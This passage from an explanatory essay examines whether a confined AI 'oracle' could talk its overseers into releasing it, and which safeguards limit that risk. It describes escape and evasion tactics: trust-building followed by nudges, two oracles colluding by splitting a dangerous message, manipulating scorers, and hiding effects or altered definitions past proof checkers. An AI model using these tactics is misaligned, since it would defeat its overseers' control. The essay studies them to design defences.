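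How well debate works also depends on the kind of question. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat consultancy when the debaters can show the judge a passage that settles the matter, and earlier work found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. A dishonest debater may also make an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater can't point to the mistake, despite knowing there must be one. Theorists call this the obfuscated argument problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes progress on this problem using stricter rules for the debaters, but a proof about such rules also needs assumptions about how reliably the human judge will apply them.

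The two systems must also really disagree. In the quiz experiment, teams gave up a correct answer more than 10% of the time when the AI systems agreed on a wrong one, compared with 1.7% overall. Two oracles with similar training might make the same mistakes without colluding, and the engineers could easily take their agreement for confirmation. The forum essay also raises the possibility that AI systems would collude, or that nobody would let the second one see the first one's lie.

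Someone also has to decide which claims to debate. Each session in Rahman's experiment took about 11 minutes and covered one claim, while a single software repair may depend on hundreds of small choices. The engineers could hold a debate about every request for a network connection. For routine repairs, they would probably debate only the answers that already looked suspicious and accept the ones they trusted without a debate.

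## Is superhuman persuasion of a wary reader possible?

An engineer who approves a repair after a quick look has stopped being wary. The oracle would find it harder to persuade the head of the pump team on a day when she expects it to try to manipulate her and has already decided to refuse. Experiments on current systems can't show how a far more capable one would affect her, so people who argue about this have to reason from gifted human persuaders, from psychology, and from other skills that machines have mastered. They also use the phrase "superhuman persuasion" for very different abilities.

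### Better than the best, or irresistible?

In the weakest sense, a superhuman persuader is one that persuades better than the best humans. Clark (2026) used the term this way in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, where he reported after the contest with the champion debaters that AI can "decisively out-persuade humans". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, probably meant something stronger. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his forecast that superhuman persuasion will arrive well before superhuman general intelligence and may lead to "some very strange outcomes". He didn't define the term, but shifting people's survey answers by a few extra points wouldn't be a very strange outcome.

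In a stronger sense, superhuman persuasion is the ability to persuade most people on most matters. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* expects a powerful AI to get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning on a loyal adviser. It doubts that the AI could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3, or that the AI would need to.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes an extreme case, a system that could reliably convince most people of any viewpoint in one conversation. Any contact with such a system would be dangerous by default, and even a company that used it only internally would have to severely restrict who learned what. In popular versions of the idea, the machine can convince anyone of anything, not just most people.

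People also disagree about what counts as persuasion. Some include bribery, blackmail and fraud, and find it obvious that a clever machine could get its way by these means. Others count only talk, and find the idea absurd. A boxed system can try all of these through text, but it can't hand over money or show anyone a weapon, so a bribe or a threat works only if the reader believes it.

The containment argument requires only that the pump oracle get one person to do one thing once, and the oracle may have hundreds of conversations in which to try. But it could be more persuasive than any human and still fail, just as an athlete who could jump higher than anyone in history still couldn't jump over a house. If the best human persuader has no chance against a prepared gatekeeper, a somewhat better one may have no chance either. Even a system that could move most people on most matters might fail,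 because the gatekeeper or her decision could be an exception.

The argument that a confined AI's words could endanger its readers requires the AI to have a fair chance of persuading a prepared reader on the matter she has prepared for. No experiment has shown that much persuasive power, though it is much less than mind control. Much of the debate overlooks this level of persuasion. Sceptics explain why nobody could hypnotize the whole world, and their opponents answer that AI has beaten debaters.

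### Gifted humans

The usual argument that superhuman persuasion is possible starts with people who are already remarkably good at persuading others. Scott Alexander makes this argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten about a scenario of very rapid AI progress that he helped write. He and his co-writers argued about whether to include what they called superpersuasion, and ended up "weakly predicting" that it is possible.

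Alexander regards charisma as an ordinary skill. He suggests that some people have more of it because they learn more from each social encounter, and that a superintelligent machine could do the same. Even if it only matched the best humans, it could combine Bill Clinton's charm, Otto von Bismarck's statecraft and Steve Jobs's power to inspire. Readers who think themselves immune to charm might still be won over by another quality, like the person he imagines protesting that she likes her favourite writer only because the writer "thinks so clearly".

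Alexander also gives a reason to expect that charisma can exceed the human maximum. If nature limited runners to 15 miles an hour, many athletes would reach that speed and nobody would stand out. Instead, Usain Bolt stands alone at the far end of a bell curve, which suggests that the record depends on how many people there are. Alexander thinks Clinton is at the end of a similar curve for charisma, so it would be a strange coincidence if Clinton had also reached the highest level possible.

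The arithmetic gives his argument limited support. If a skill follows a bell curve, the best person in a village of 100 is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, the best in a city of a million about 4.8, and the best in a world of eight billion about 6.3. These figures aren't natural limits, since each would rise if the population were larger.

But a persuader's success, unlike a runner's speed, depends on someone else, the listener. A bell curve of talent doesn't show how much the most resistant listeners will yield. There may even have been some bunching in the debaters' contest, where the AI did no better than coached champions when it wrote as little as they did. If so, the limit was on what a persuader can do with a few hundred words.

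The great persuaders Alexander cites also sometimes failed with the people who mattered most. Jobs lost a power struggle at Apple in 1985 because he could not win over its board. Bismarck had to resign in 1890, after nearly three decades in power, because he could not persuade the young Kaiser Wilhelm II to keep him. In both cases, whoever had the authority to decide was already opposed, much as a gatekeeper would be. A better persuader might have succeeded, but these failures show that fame for persuading crowds is a poor guide to success with one determined opponent.

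Many other extreme cases involved more than words. Charles Manson, who led his followers to commit murder, also used drugs and controlled how they lived. Daryl Davis, a black musician, has persuaded members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it by befriending them, often over years. A system behind a text terminal can't isolate its reader from her family or meet her in person, but it could be good company for a long time. Davis's example is the more worrying one for the pump team, because he changed people who began as his enemies without threatening or deceiving them.

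### Adults and children

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues compare superhuman persuasion, which they say may be hard to picture, to an intelligent adult's ability to persuade a child to do things that are bad for the child. A machine might have the same kinds of advantage over an adult: more knowledge, better reasoning, greater skill at manipulation, and a willingness to ignore ethical limits.

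The comparison illustrates that the weaker party may not notice what is happening, but it is less useful for estimating how often the stronger party succeeds. Adults reason better than a tired three-year-old but can't always persuade one to put on shoes. They also get their way with children by controlling the food, the money and the front door. The pump oracle controls none of these, and the engineers control its power supply.

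Bengio and colleagues point out that power is often concentrated. In a dictatorship or a company with a strict hierarchy, an AI that influences the leader doesn't have to influence everybody below. Confinement has the same weakness if one person can release the AI. The AI would presumably find that person easier to persuade if it knew their doubts, vanity and sense of humour.

They also expect that a superintelligent system might find methods of manipulation unlike any that people have learned to resist, just as Go programs found moves that the best players had never imagined. Warnings about flattery and false urgency would not help much against a method nobody has seen before. This is possible, but Go programs found their moves by playing enormous numbers of games and learning the exact result of each, and a boxed system can't practise on people that way.

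Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a smart enough AI could likely manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. They make this claim in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As evidence they mention only one of Yudkowsky's AI-box games, which he won, though he lost two others.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that readers often mistake superhuman persuasion for their main argument. That argument is closer to Vinge's point about helpful advice. If someone builds new technology from the AI's instructions without fully understanding them, the AI is in effect acting in the world through that person. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think the box fails even if a wary reader never gives in to requests for release.

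### A small edge with many readers

A system with many readers can be dangerous even if it can't persuade a typical one. Suppose that 200 hospitals each have a boxed oracle and one gatekeeper, and that the gatekeepers' resistance follows a bell curve. If the oracles can persuade only gatekeepers who are at least three standard deviations less resistant than average, about one gatekeeper in 740 is at risk, and the chance that at least one of the 200 gives in is about 24%. If the oracles improve by half a standard deviation, about one gatekeeper in 160 is at risk, and the chance rises to 71%. The average gatekeeper would still be very safe, and might truthfully report that her oracle had never come close to persuading her.

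Human salespeople's success also depends a good deal on finding the right customers and approaching many of them. Sceptics take this as a sign that persuasive skill matters less than people think, and it does suggest that approaching more people can substitute for skill. But the pump team's oracle has only one gatekeeper. It can't look for a more suggestible one, or try another hospital if it annoys the one it has.

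Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some people are harder to persuade than others, so an AI that tries and fails may give away part of its plan. If one gatekeeper reported a suspicious request, the other 199 could hear about it the same day, and the calculation above would no longer hold. But they argue that an AI could first spend a long time earning trust, and then only nudge a person who was already hesitating between two actions. Such a nudge would give the person little to report. An AI that expected its makers to replace it soon might also decide to take the risk.

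### Mercier and the vigilant listener

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has made one of the best-known cases against the idea that people are gullible. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that communication lasts only if listeners benefit from it on average. If our ancestors had believed whatever anybody told them, others would have exploited them until listening no longer benefited them. He concludes that people evolved what he calls open vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already believe, examine the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well.

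Mercier thinks history supports this. Propaganda and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and demagogues tend to succeed by voicing what their audiences already think. Communist forces held thousands of Americans prisoner in the Korean War and put many of them through political re-education, but only 21 refused to go home in the end.

He also rejects the common belief that people become credulous when they are tired or distracted. In his view, the oldest part of our vigilance is a tendency to reject whatever doesn't fit our existing beliefs, and the more sophisticated parts let us accept surprising claims. A person too tired or distracted to use the sophisticated parts should therefore become more stubborn. If he is right, an oracle would gain nothing by exhausting the head of the pump team. A few AI-box gatekeepers gave in after about four hours, but nobody can tell whether fatigue or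 a good argument was responsible.

The best reply to Mercier uses his own theory of open vigilance, which holds that people's vigilance should let through good reasons from a competent and apparently well-meaning source. A capable AI system could meet all these conditions, and once readers trusted it as an adviser, it would hardly need to argue. The prisoners in Korea, by contrast, had every reason to distrust their captors.

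Vigilance also evolved among people of roughly equal ability. A listener can often catch a human liar because the liar forgets details, shows nerves or has a bad reputation with the neighbours. The pump oracle shows no nerves and has no local reputation to check, and it may remember every word of the past year's conversations. People have done poorly at noticing a chatbot's false claims, which fits the worry that vigilance works less well against an AI, although Mercier could fairly answer that the volunteers had little at stake.

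His argument is strongest where a claim conflicts with something the reader already believes and where mistakes would have serious consequences for her. A request for release is that kind of case if she recognizes it as one. If it looks like a routine change to the network settings, it may never trigger her vigilance.

Too much vigilance also does harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists super-persuasion as a threat to society's ability to make good decisions, along with the opposite danger, that people become so stubborn about AI persuasion that they ignore accurate and important advice. A gatekeeper can protect herself by refusing as a matter of policy, but a government that treated every AI argument as a trick would lose most of the benefit of the AI.

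### Learning to persuade from noisy results

On one view, machines will master persuasion much later than mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer. A chess program gets a result within minutes, but someone who tries to persuade people may wait months and never get a clear one, because people hide their opinions, change them for other reasons, or go along with a request while privately disagreeing.

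A rough calculation shows how serious the noise is. Suppose one style of argument moves people one point further than another on a scale of 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points across individual results. By the usual statistical rules, a system would need about 6,300 conversations in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the pump team held twenty conversations a day with its oracle, this would take more than twenty months. The oracle would also lack the scores it needs for this comparison, because the engineers don't rate their agreement after each conversation.

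However, an AI need not do all its learning while confined. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to sceptics by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day and asks how efficiently a system would have to learn to extract something useful about people from them. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, while self-driving cars took decades, so today's machines are not the fastest possible learners. Hackenburg's team also found that a model could improve measurably with some 56,000 conversations, a tiny fraction of one day's traffic.

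Ordinary chat records are less useful for learning persuasion than their number suggests, because hardly any show whether someone changed her mind. Even fewer show a prepared person agreeing to something dangerous. A system could become excellent at arguing about taxes and still have to guess what would persuade a gatekeeper. The shortage of feedback is therefore a weak reason to expect systems to be poor persuaders in general, but a fairly good reason to doubt that a system's first attempt to persuade a wary reader would be exceptionally skillful.

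### How much is left to gain?

Perhaps no amount of learning would help, because the limit lies in the listener. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish chess, where human limitations are so severe that machines easily surpass us, from activities with a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random. They place forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests in the second group, and think trained people are already close to the limit in both. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either, particularly teams of humans using simple automated tools.

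The prediction matters to them because it affects how hard an AI is to confine. They call keeping a "galaxy brain" in a box a terrifying prospect, but write that control becomes much easier if AI systems are not far more capable than people who use AI, especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to most tests of persuasion because the participants risk nothing by being persuaded. In one evaluation they discuss, people only said whether they believed a claim. In another, they could give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do without any pressure. Neither shows whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous. The objection applies equally to most later experiments, including those with donations to Save the Children.

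AI Futures Project agrees that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason why humans should already be at the limit. It argues that forecasters who seemed the best possible have repeatedly been surpassed. In 1980, someone might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. In 2010, the same person would have chosen the "superforecasters", gifted amateurs identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and in 2020, teams of superforecasters. Likewise, it argues, someone who had never left a small village could not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

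The group also argues that evolution never pushed humans to be perfect forecasters. That argument is weaker for persuasion. Winning allies, mates and arguments must have mattered more to our ancestors than the kind of forecasting tested in tournaments, so persuasion is one of the skills humans are most likely to be good at already. Resisting other people's persuasion mattered too. This makes a huge gap between the best human and the best possible persuader less likely than a huge gap in mathematics, though it doesn't rule one out.

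Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, appeared about a year after the essay and claims that events are already refuting both predictions. It reports that language models now forecast better than the median member of the public, and that a simple extrapolation has them matching superforecasters by mid-2027. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor to the chess master David Levy, who won a bet that no computer would beat him between 1968 and 1978, then predicted in 1996 that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later.

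The reply cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, won most of its debates with humans. But changing someone's view in a debate is different from getting them to act against their own interests, so the experiment doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The reply also mentions suicides linked to chatbots, and a man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot may have encouraged him. These people did act against their interests, but the cases don't show how much the chatbot contributed, or whether a trained human with the same access would have had less influence. None of these people was guarding against persuasion.

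The quiz experiment with paid human persuaders tests the prediction somewhat better, since people lost money if they followed false advice, and more of them followed the AI's than a human's. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders weren't professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor also aren't sure how to treat minor human weaknesses such as limited patience, so an AI that wins by writing thirty claims where a debater writes ten might not count as more persuasive in their sense.

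The difference doesn't matter to the pump team, because a patient oracle can do as much harm as an eloquent one. The phrase "against their own self-interest" is a bigger problem. If the head of the team connects the oracle because she has come to believe that this will save patients, she is acting for what she cares about most. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can talk people into knowingly harming themselves, the oracle could still persuade her to connect it.

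There is little reason to think that persuasive ability stops at the level of the best humans, and even less since the contest with the debaters. There is better reason to think that each further gain has less effect on a reader who understands the danger and has rules to fall back on. How much less is a guess, and it depends on whether the system has to overcome her objections or can find something she already wants.

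### What laboratories and official bodies have decided

Institutions have had trouble deciding how to classify the risk from persuasion. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, AI safety researcher Beth Barnes was moderately confident that powerful persuasion matters for catastrophic risk. But she was unsure whether to call it a separate threat, an example of the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals, or just one of the ways the world may change.

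The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for dealing with severe risks, appeared in December 2023 and tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous AI. Its highest level for persuasion, "critical", applied to a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The framework now concentrates on dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasive ability no longer triggers the framework's safeguards by itself, though removing the category doesn't mean that OpenAI found the danger to be imaginary.

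Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later, when the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. This is close to the ability to persuade most people on most matters. A model need not beat the best humans to reach the threshold, since a merely good persuader could do so by talking to millions of people, and outperforming every debating champion would not necessarily be enough.

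The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks that signatories developing the most advanced models should assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks. The code's description of manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". The second group could include a gatekeeper, although the drafters were presumably thinking of ministers and generals.

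The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, covers influence and manipulation under malicious use. It found that, in experiments, AI-generated content could be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs. It also found that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. The debaters' results, published four months later, go further than the first finding.

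Google DeepMind's threshold and the international report both treat manipulation mainly as something that people do to other people with AI. If a confined system manipulated its own operators, most institutions would class that as loss of control. A developer could therefore test a model's effect on voters under one heading and its tendency to escape under another, without ever testing whether the model can persuade the developer's own staff to help it. OpenAI's old "critical" level, which described a reader who acts against her own interests, was closer to the gatekeeper's problem than any risk the company now tracks.

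## Can a boxed system's output be made safe to read?

Most of the defences so far depend on the reader. She can expect manipulation, refuse every request for release as a matter of policy, or have a second AI argue the other side. Designers can also try to make the text less dangerous, even to a tired or trusting reader. They can limit how much the system writes, remove its incentive to influence anyone, and, for some questions, have a machine check the answer.

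### How much can a short answer carry?

A bit is the amount of information in one yes-or-no answer. Each extra bit doubles the number of messages a system can choose from, so k bits allow 2^k messages. The pump team's oracle can send eight possible messages with three yes-or-no answers, and 1,048,576 with twenty.

Ordinary writing carries much more. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that printed English contains about one bit per letter. The figure is low because readers can often guess the next letter. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a consistent estimate from a language model, about 3.7 bits for each chunk of three or four characters.

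At six characters a word, counting the space, and one bit a character, 20 bits is only three or four words. In the contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues, the debaters' 54-word replies carried about 324 bits each, and the AI systems' 294-word replies about 1,764. Even 324 bits allow some 10^97 different messages, far more than any system could examine one by one. An AI held to human length and speed also argued as well as coached champions, so a 54-word limit is much too generous for a wary gatekeeper.

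Short answers add up, though. Twenty yes-or-no questions every working day yield 5,000 bits in a year, as much information as 800 words of English. Somebody could even extract a whole computer program by asking about one bit at a time. But a "yes" means nothing without its question, and the engineers write the questions. If they ask whether a valve is worn, the oracle can't use its answer to bring up the network connection.

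Counting bits shows how many messages the oracle can choose from, but not how much effect the chosen one will have, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concede in *Thinking inside the box*. The effect depends on what the head of the team has already decided to do with each answer. If she asks whether it is safe to connect the oracle to the network and intends to follow its advice, one bit is enough to release it. If she asks whether the hospital should stop using this model of pump, one bit can take hundreds of pumps away from patients.

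### An oracle with nothing to gain from its readers

A limit on length also doesn't remove the reasons a system might have for choosing a harmful answer. Rewarding an oracle for correct predictions can create such a reason, since the oracle then has an incentive to make predictions that come true because people believe them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors read the prediction and withdraw their money, and the company fails.

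Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, look for a design that would be safe even in a very bad case. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escape would bring it the highest possible reward, and that at least one of the messages it could send would get it out. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. People ask about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
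2. The oracle gives its answer, o, without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. Usually, the oracle receives a reward of zero, whatever it answered, and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. Occasionally, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone for good. An automatic system waits for the real value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

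The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if an erasure occurred and 0 otherwise, and S is the accuracy score. S must be a proper scoring rule, meaning the oracle gets the best score on average by giving its honest expectation. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

Suppose the pump team asks how many pumps will fail next month. If nobody hears a forecast, the number will be either 10 or 20, with equal probability. An answer of 15 is wrong by 5 in both cases and scores −25. An answer of 10 scores 0 half the time and −100 the other half, which averages −50, so the honest answer of 15 scores better on average.

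But an alarming answer might score better if people read it. Suppose a forecast of 40 would scare the engineers into withdrawing exactly 40 pumps and recording them all as failures, while a forecast of 15 would change nothing. An ordinary oracle would score 0 for saying 40 and −25 for saying 15, so it would say 40. A counterfactual oracle is scored for accuracy only if its forecast is erased before anyone reads it, and in that case 10 or 20 pumps fail whatever it said. With a 1% chance of erasure, its average score is −0.25 for saying 15 and −6.5 for saying 40, so it says 15. It also has no reason to send a message that would get it freed, because its score is already set at zero by the time anyone reads the message.

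The oracle could still frighten someone unintentionally with an honest forecast of bad news. The design removes a motive for harmful text without examining the text, and it works only under certain conditions. The oracle must optimize only for its reward on the current question. It must also have no influence over the random event. In the pump example, it would prevent erasures if it could, because it loses points only when they happen. The automatic scorer must also be hard to manipulate, or the oracle could tailor its answer to the scorer instead of the engineers.

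People must also do without any answer that is erased. If the engineers ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, the first may foresee this and predict what will happen once they have read the second one's answer. The two oracles would then be forecasting a world that one of them can influence, which the design is meant to prevent.

### The wrong world

A counterfactual oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, although people usually do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the effect of reading the answer by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to earn 6 would therefore earn 7.8 if the network predicted 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero in rounds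 where the forecast was erased before anyone read it, but not in rounds where people read it.

Only one forecast for this company would come true after people read it. It has to satisfy o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o, which gives 10.5. An ordinary oracle would aim for that number, and the forecast would be right partly because it influenced the outcome.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that the counterfactual answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, whereas anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer. The oracle could instead be asked for a forecast that stays true after publication, but there may be several. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. An answer of 10% would be correct because investors would stay away, and an answer of 90% would be correct because they would invest. The oracle's choice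 of answer would therefore change the company's chances, and her question gives it no basis for choosing.

He proposes that the oracle give a range set by a mathematical rule, so that it has nothing to choose. In simple cases, the range runs from what would happen without a forecast to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach if they kept asking for a forecast and reacting to it. For the imaginary company, the range is 6 to 10.5. A range would tell the founder less than a single number, but the oracle could not steer her by choosing which number to give.

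For warnings, it is often useful to ask an oracle what would happen if nobody heard its forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to use the prediction to prevent what it predicts. For example, an oracle might predict that 15 pumps will fail if nobody hears its forecast. Engineers can then service the pumps to try to prevent the failures.

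### Training without a stake in the outcome

The counterfactual design also assumes the oracle pursues the reward its makers chose. If training gave it a different aim, a reward of zero won't stop it from writing whatever serves that aim. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore want to avoid giving the system any preference about the world, instead of containing a system that already has one.

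Their predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, based on a fixed collection of data. Its training never uses what happens after people read its answers, so training doesn't favour answers with useful side effects. The data also distinguish facts from people's claims. If a person in the data writes that he wants power, the predictor should treat this as evidence about him rather than imitate it. Before an answer goes out, another check uses the predictor to estimate how much more harm the answer might do than silence, and withholds the answer if the difference is too great.

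Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards that. The proof doesn't cover ordinary prediction errors or people who misuse accurate answers. Much of the safety also depends on separating facts from claims. Bengio and colleagues describe what that step must achieve but don't supply a finished method.

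### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, again relies on short answers. People draw up a list of answers that they believe cannot lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle has to pick one. They always read the answer, act on it, and reward the oracle once they see the result. If the list contains five companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week, the oracle might get a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0.5 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

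One way to make the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Nobody knows that length, and it can't be the same for every question, since a single "yes" can be dangerous. The pump team would do better to decide in advance how it will respond to each answer. If the engineers have written and tested five repairs themselves and ask which will last longest, a hostile oracle can at worst make them install the poorest of the five. This limits the damage however intelligent the oracle is, unless one of the five has a flaw that the engineers missed and the oracle found.

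Like the counterfactual oracle, this oracle must care only about its next reward. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless one at a time but add up to something dangerous. Two oracles could do the same together. Suppose people consider any five-bit message safe but need to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half before they ask for the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if that message gets them out.

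The choice of question also matters more than it does with a counterfactual oracle. If the engineers ask which of five manufacturers will sell the hospital the most pumps next year, and then buy from whichever one the oracle names, every answer will turn out to be correct and earn the full reward. The oracle can then choose a manufacturer for some other reason, perhaps because that company's pumps are the easiest to break into. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions where hearing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

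People can still ask the oracle questions of judgement if they arrange a fair comparison. To find out which research project deserves money, they can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. This costs an extra grant, and the people who judge the results could favour the oracle's project because they know which one it is.

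### Answers that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can use an answer without reading the argument for it. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) suggested studying oracles limited to mathematics as a concrete way to make progress on safer question-answering systems. They also warned that a more general system might exploit flaws in such a tool to give answers that are hard for people to verify.

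Proof-checking software reduces that danger. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked completely, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for people. Lean, the program most popular with mathematicians, rejects a proof with a faulty step however well it is written, so an oracle can't use eloquence or knowledge of its readers' weaknesses to get a faulty proof accepted.

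The proof can also be far too long for anyone to read. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is more than 13.4 million lines long, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a mathematician's account of checking it. The theorem itself fits on one line: if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n.

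Somebody still has to read that line. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a version in Lean's language that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. The statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, though no proof of it would pass. A gatekeeper would worry more about the opposite mistake, a statement that is true and provable but weaker than its reader thinks.

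The 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, with results produced by an unreleased model, show how much checking remains. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal proofs as it obtained them. It soon withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had a complete formal proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

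Xena later found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, and some of the formal work was probably unfinished. The proofs that Lean checked are sound, but a reader who hears only that a paper "comes with Lean code" may think Lean checked more than it did. A deceptive oracle could exploit the same assumption.

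Reading the statement can be a big job too. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's standard library doesn't yet contain. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena calls the proof itself by far the best evidence that those definitions are right, presumably because a garbled version would be very hard to prove. The proof is less reassuring about deliberate changes than about accidental errors, because a system could choose to alter a definition in a way that keeps the theorem provable.

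Lean has had a bug that affected its reliability, and an oracle might find another before anybody else does. Checking a proof also means running the oracle's code, which could in theory delete files, so the mathematician who checked the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem kept the code in an isolated part of his computer.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. Accepting a proof without studying it is a drawback for a mathematician, but it partly protects a gatekeeper, because an argument she never reads can't influence her. If she wants to understand why a theorem is true, she will need an explanation, which means reading the oracle's prose again.

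The pump engineers could use the same method for software. They write down what a repair must achieve, for example that the pump never delivers more than the set dose. The oracle supplies the code and a proof that it meets this requirement, and a checker confirms the proof, so nobody has to trust the oracle about the dose. But if the requirement doesn't mention the pump's radio, the code could deliver every dose correctly, also send messages to the building next door, and still pass the check. The method protects the engineers from persuasion, but it protects them from hidden effects only if they thought to rule those effects out.

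### A message from another star

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, ask whether people could safely read a message from extraterrestrials, whose motives nobody can check. A short message might cause panic just by threatening to blow up the sun. People could print a picture or plain text and study it on paper, where only its meaning could do harm. But a long message might need a computer. If the senders had compressed it, they would have to supply a program to unpack it, and readers would have to run that program.

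In Hippke and Learned's most dangerous case, the message contains an AI that offers to answer questions. Scientists run it on a computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, or tells a guard that it can save his dying daughter. Hippke and Learned conclude that the AI will eventually escape, because the chance of escape is never zero.

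That conclusion assumes that the risk doesn't shrink too quickly over time. A small risk that stays the same every year does add up, but if it starts at 1% and halves every year because the guards learn from experience, the total never reaches 2%. Their claim that nobody can be certain such a message is safe is better supported, though the same is true of most letters from strangers. They still "strongly encourage" people to read it, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large.

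People who question a boxed system have more control than people who receive a message from space. They can choose the question, insist on a format, refuse to run code and decide what the system gets rewarded for. But the system may have learned from a vast amount of human writing and can adjust its next answer within seconds, while extraterrestrials would probably know little about their readers and would have to wait years for a reply. Plain text therefore protects readers better against extraterrestrials than against a boxed system.

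### What each restriction costs

The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose among possibilities people have already thought of. It can't add a sixth repair to a list of five or warn the engineers about a fault they never asked about. Yet people would want a very intelligent system largely for ideas they couldn't have had themselves.

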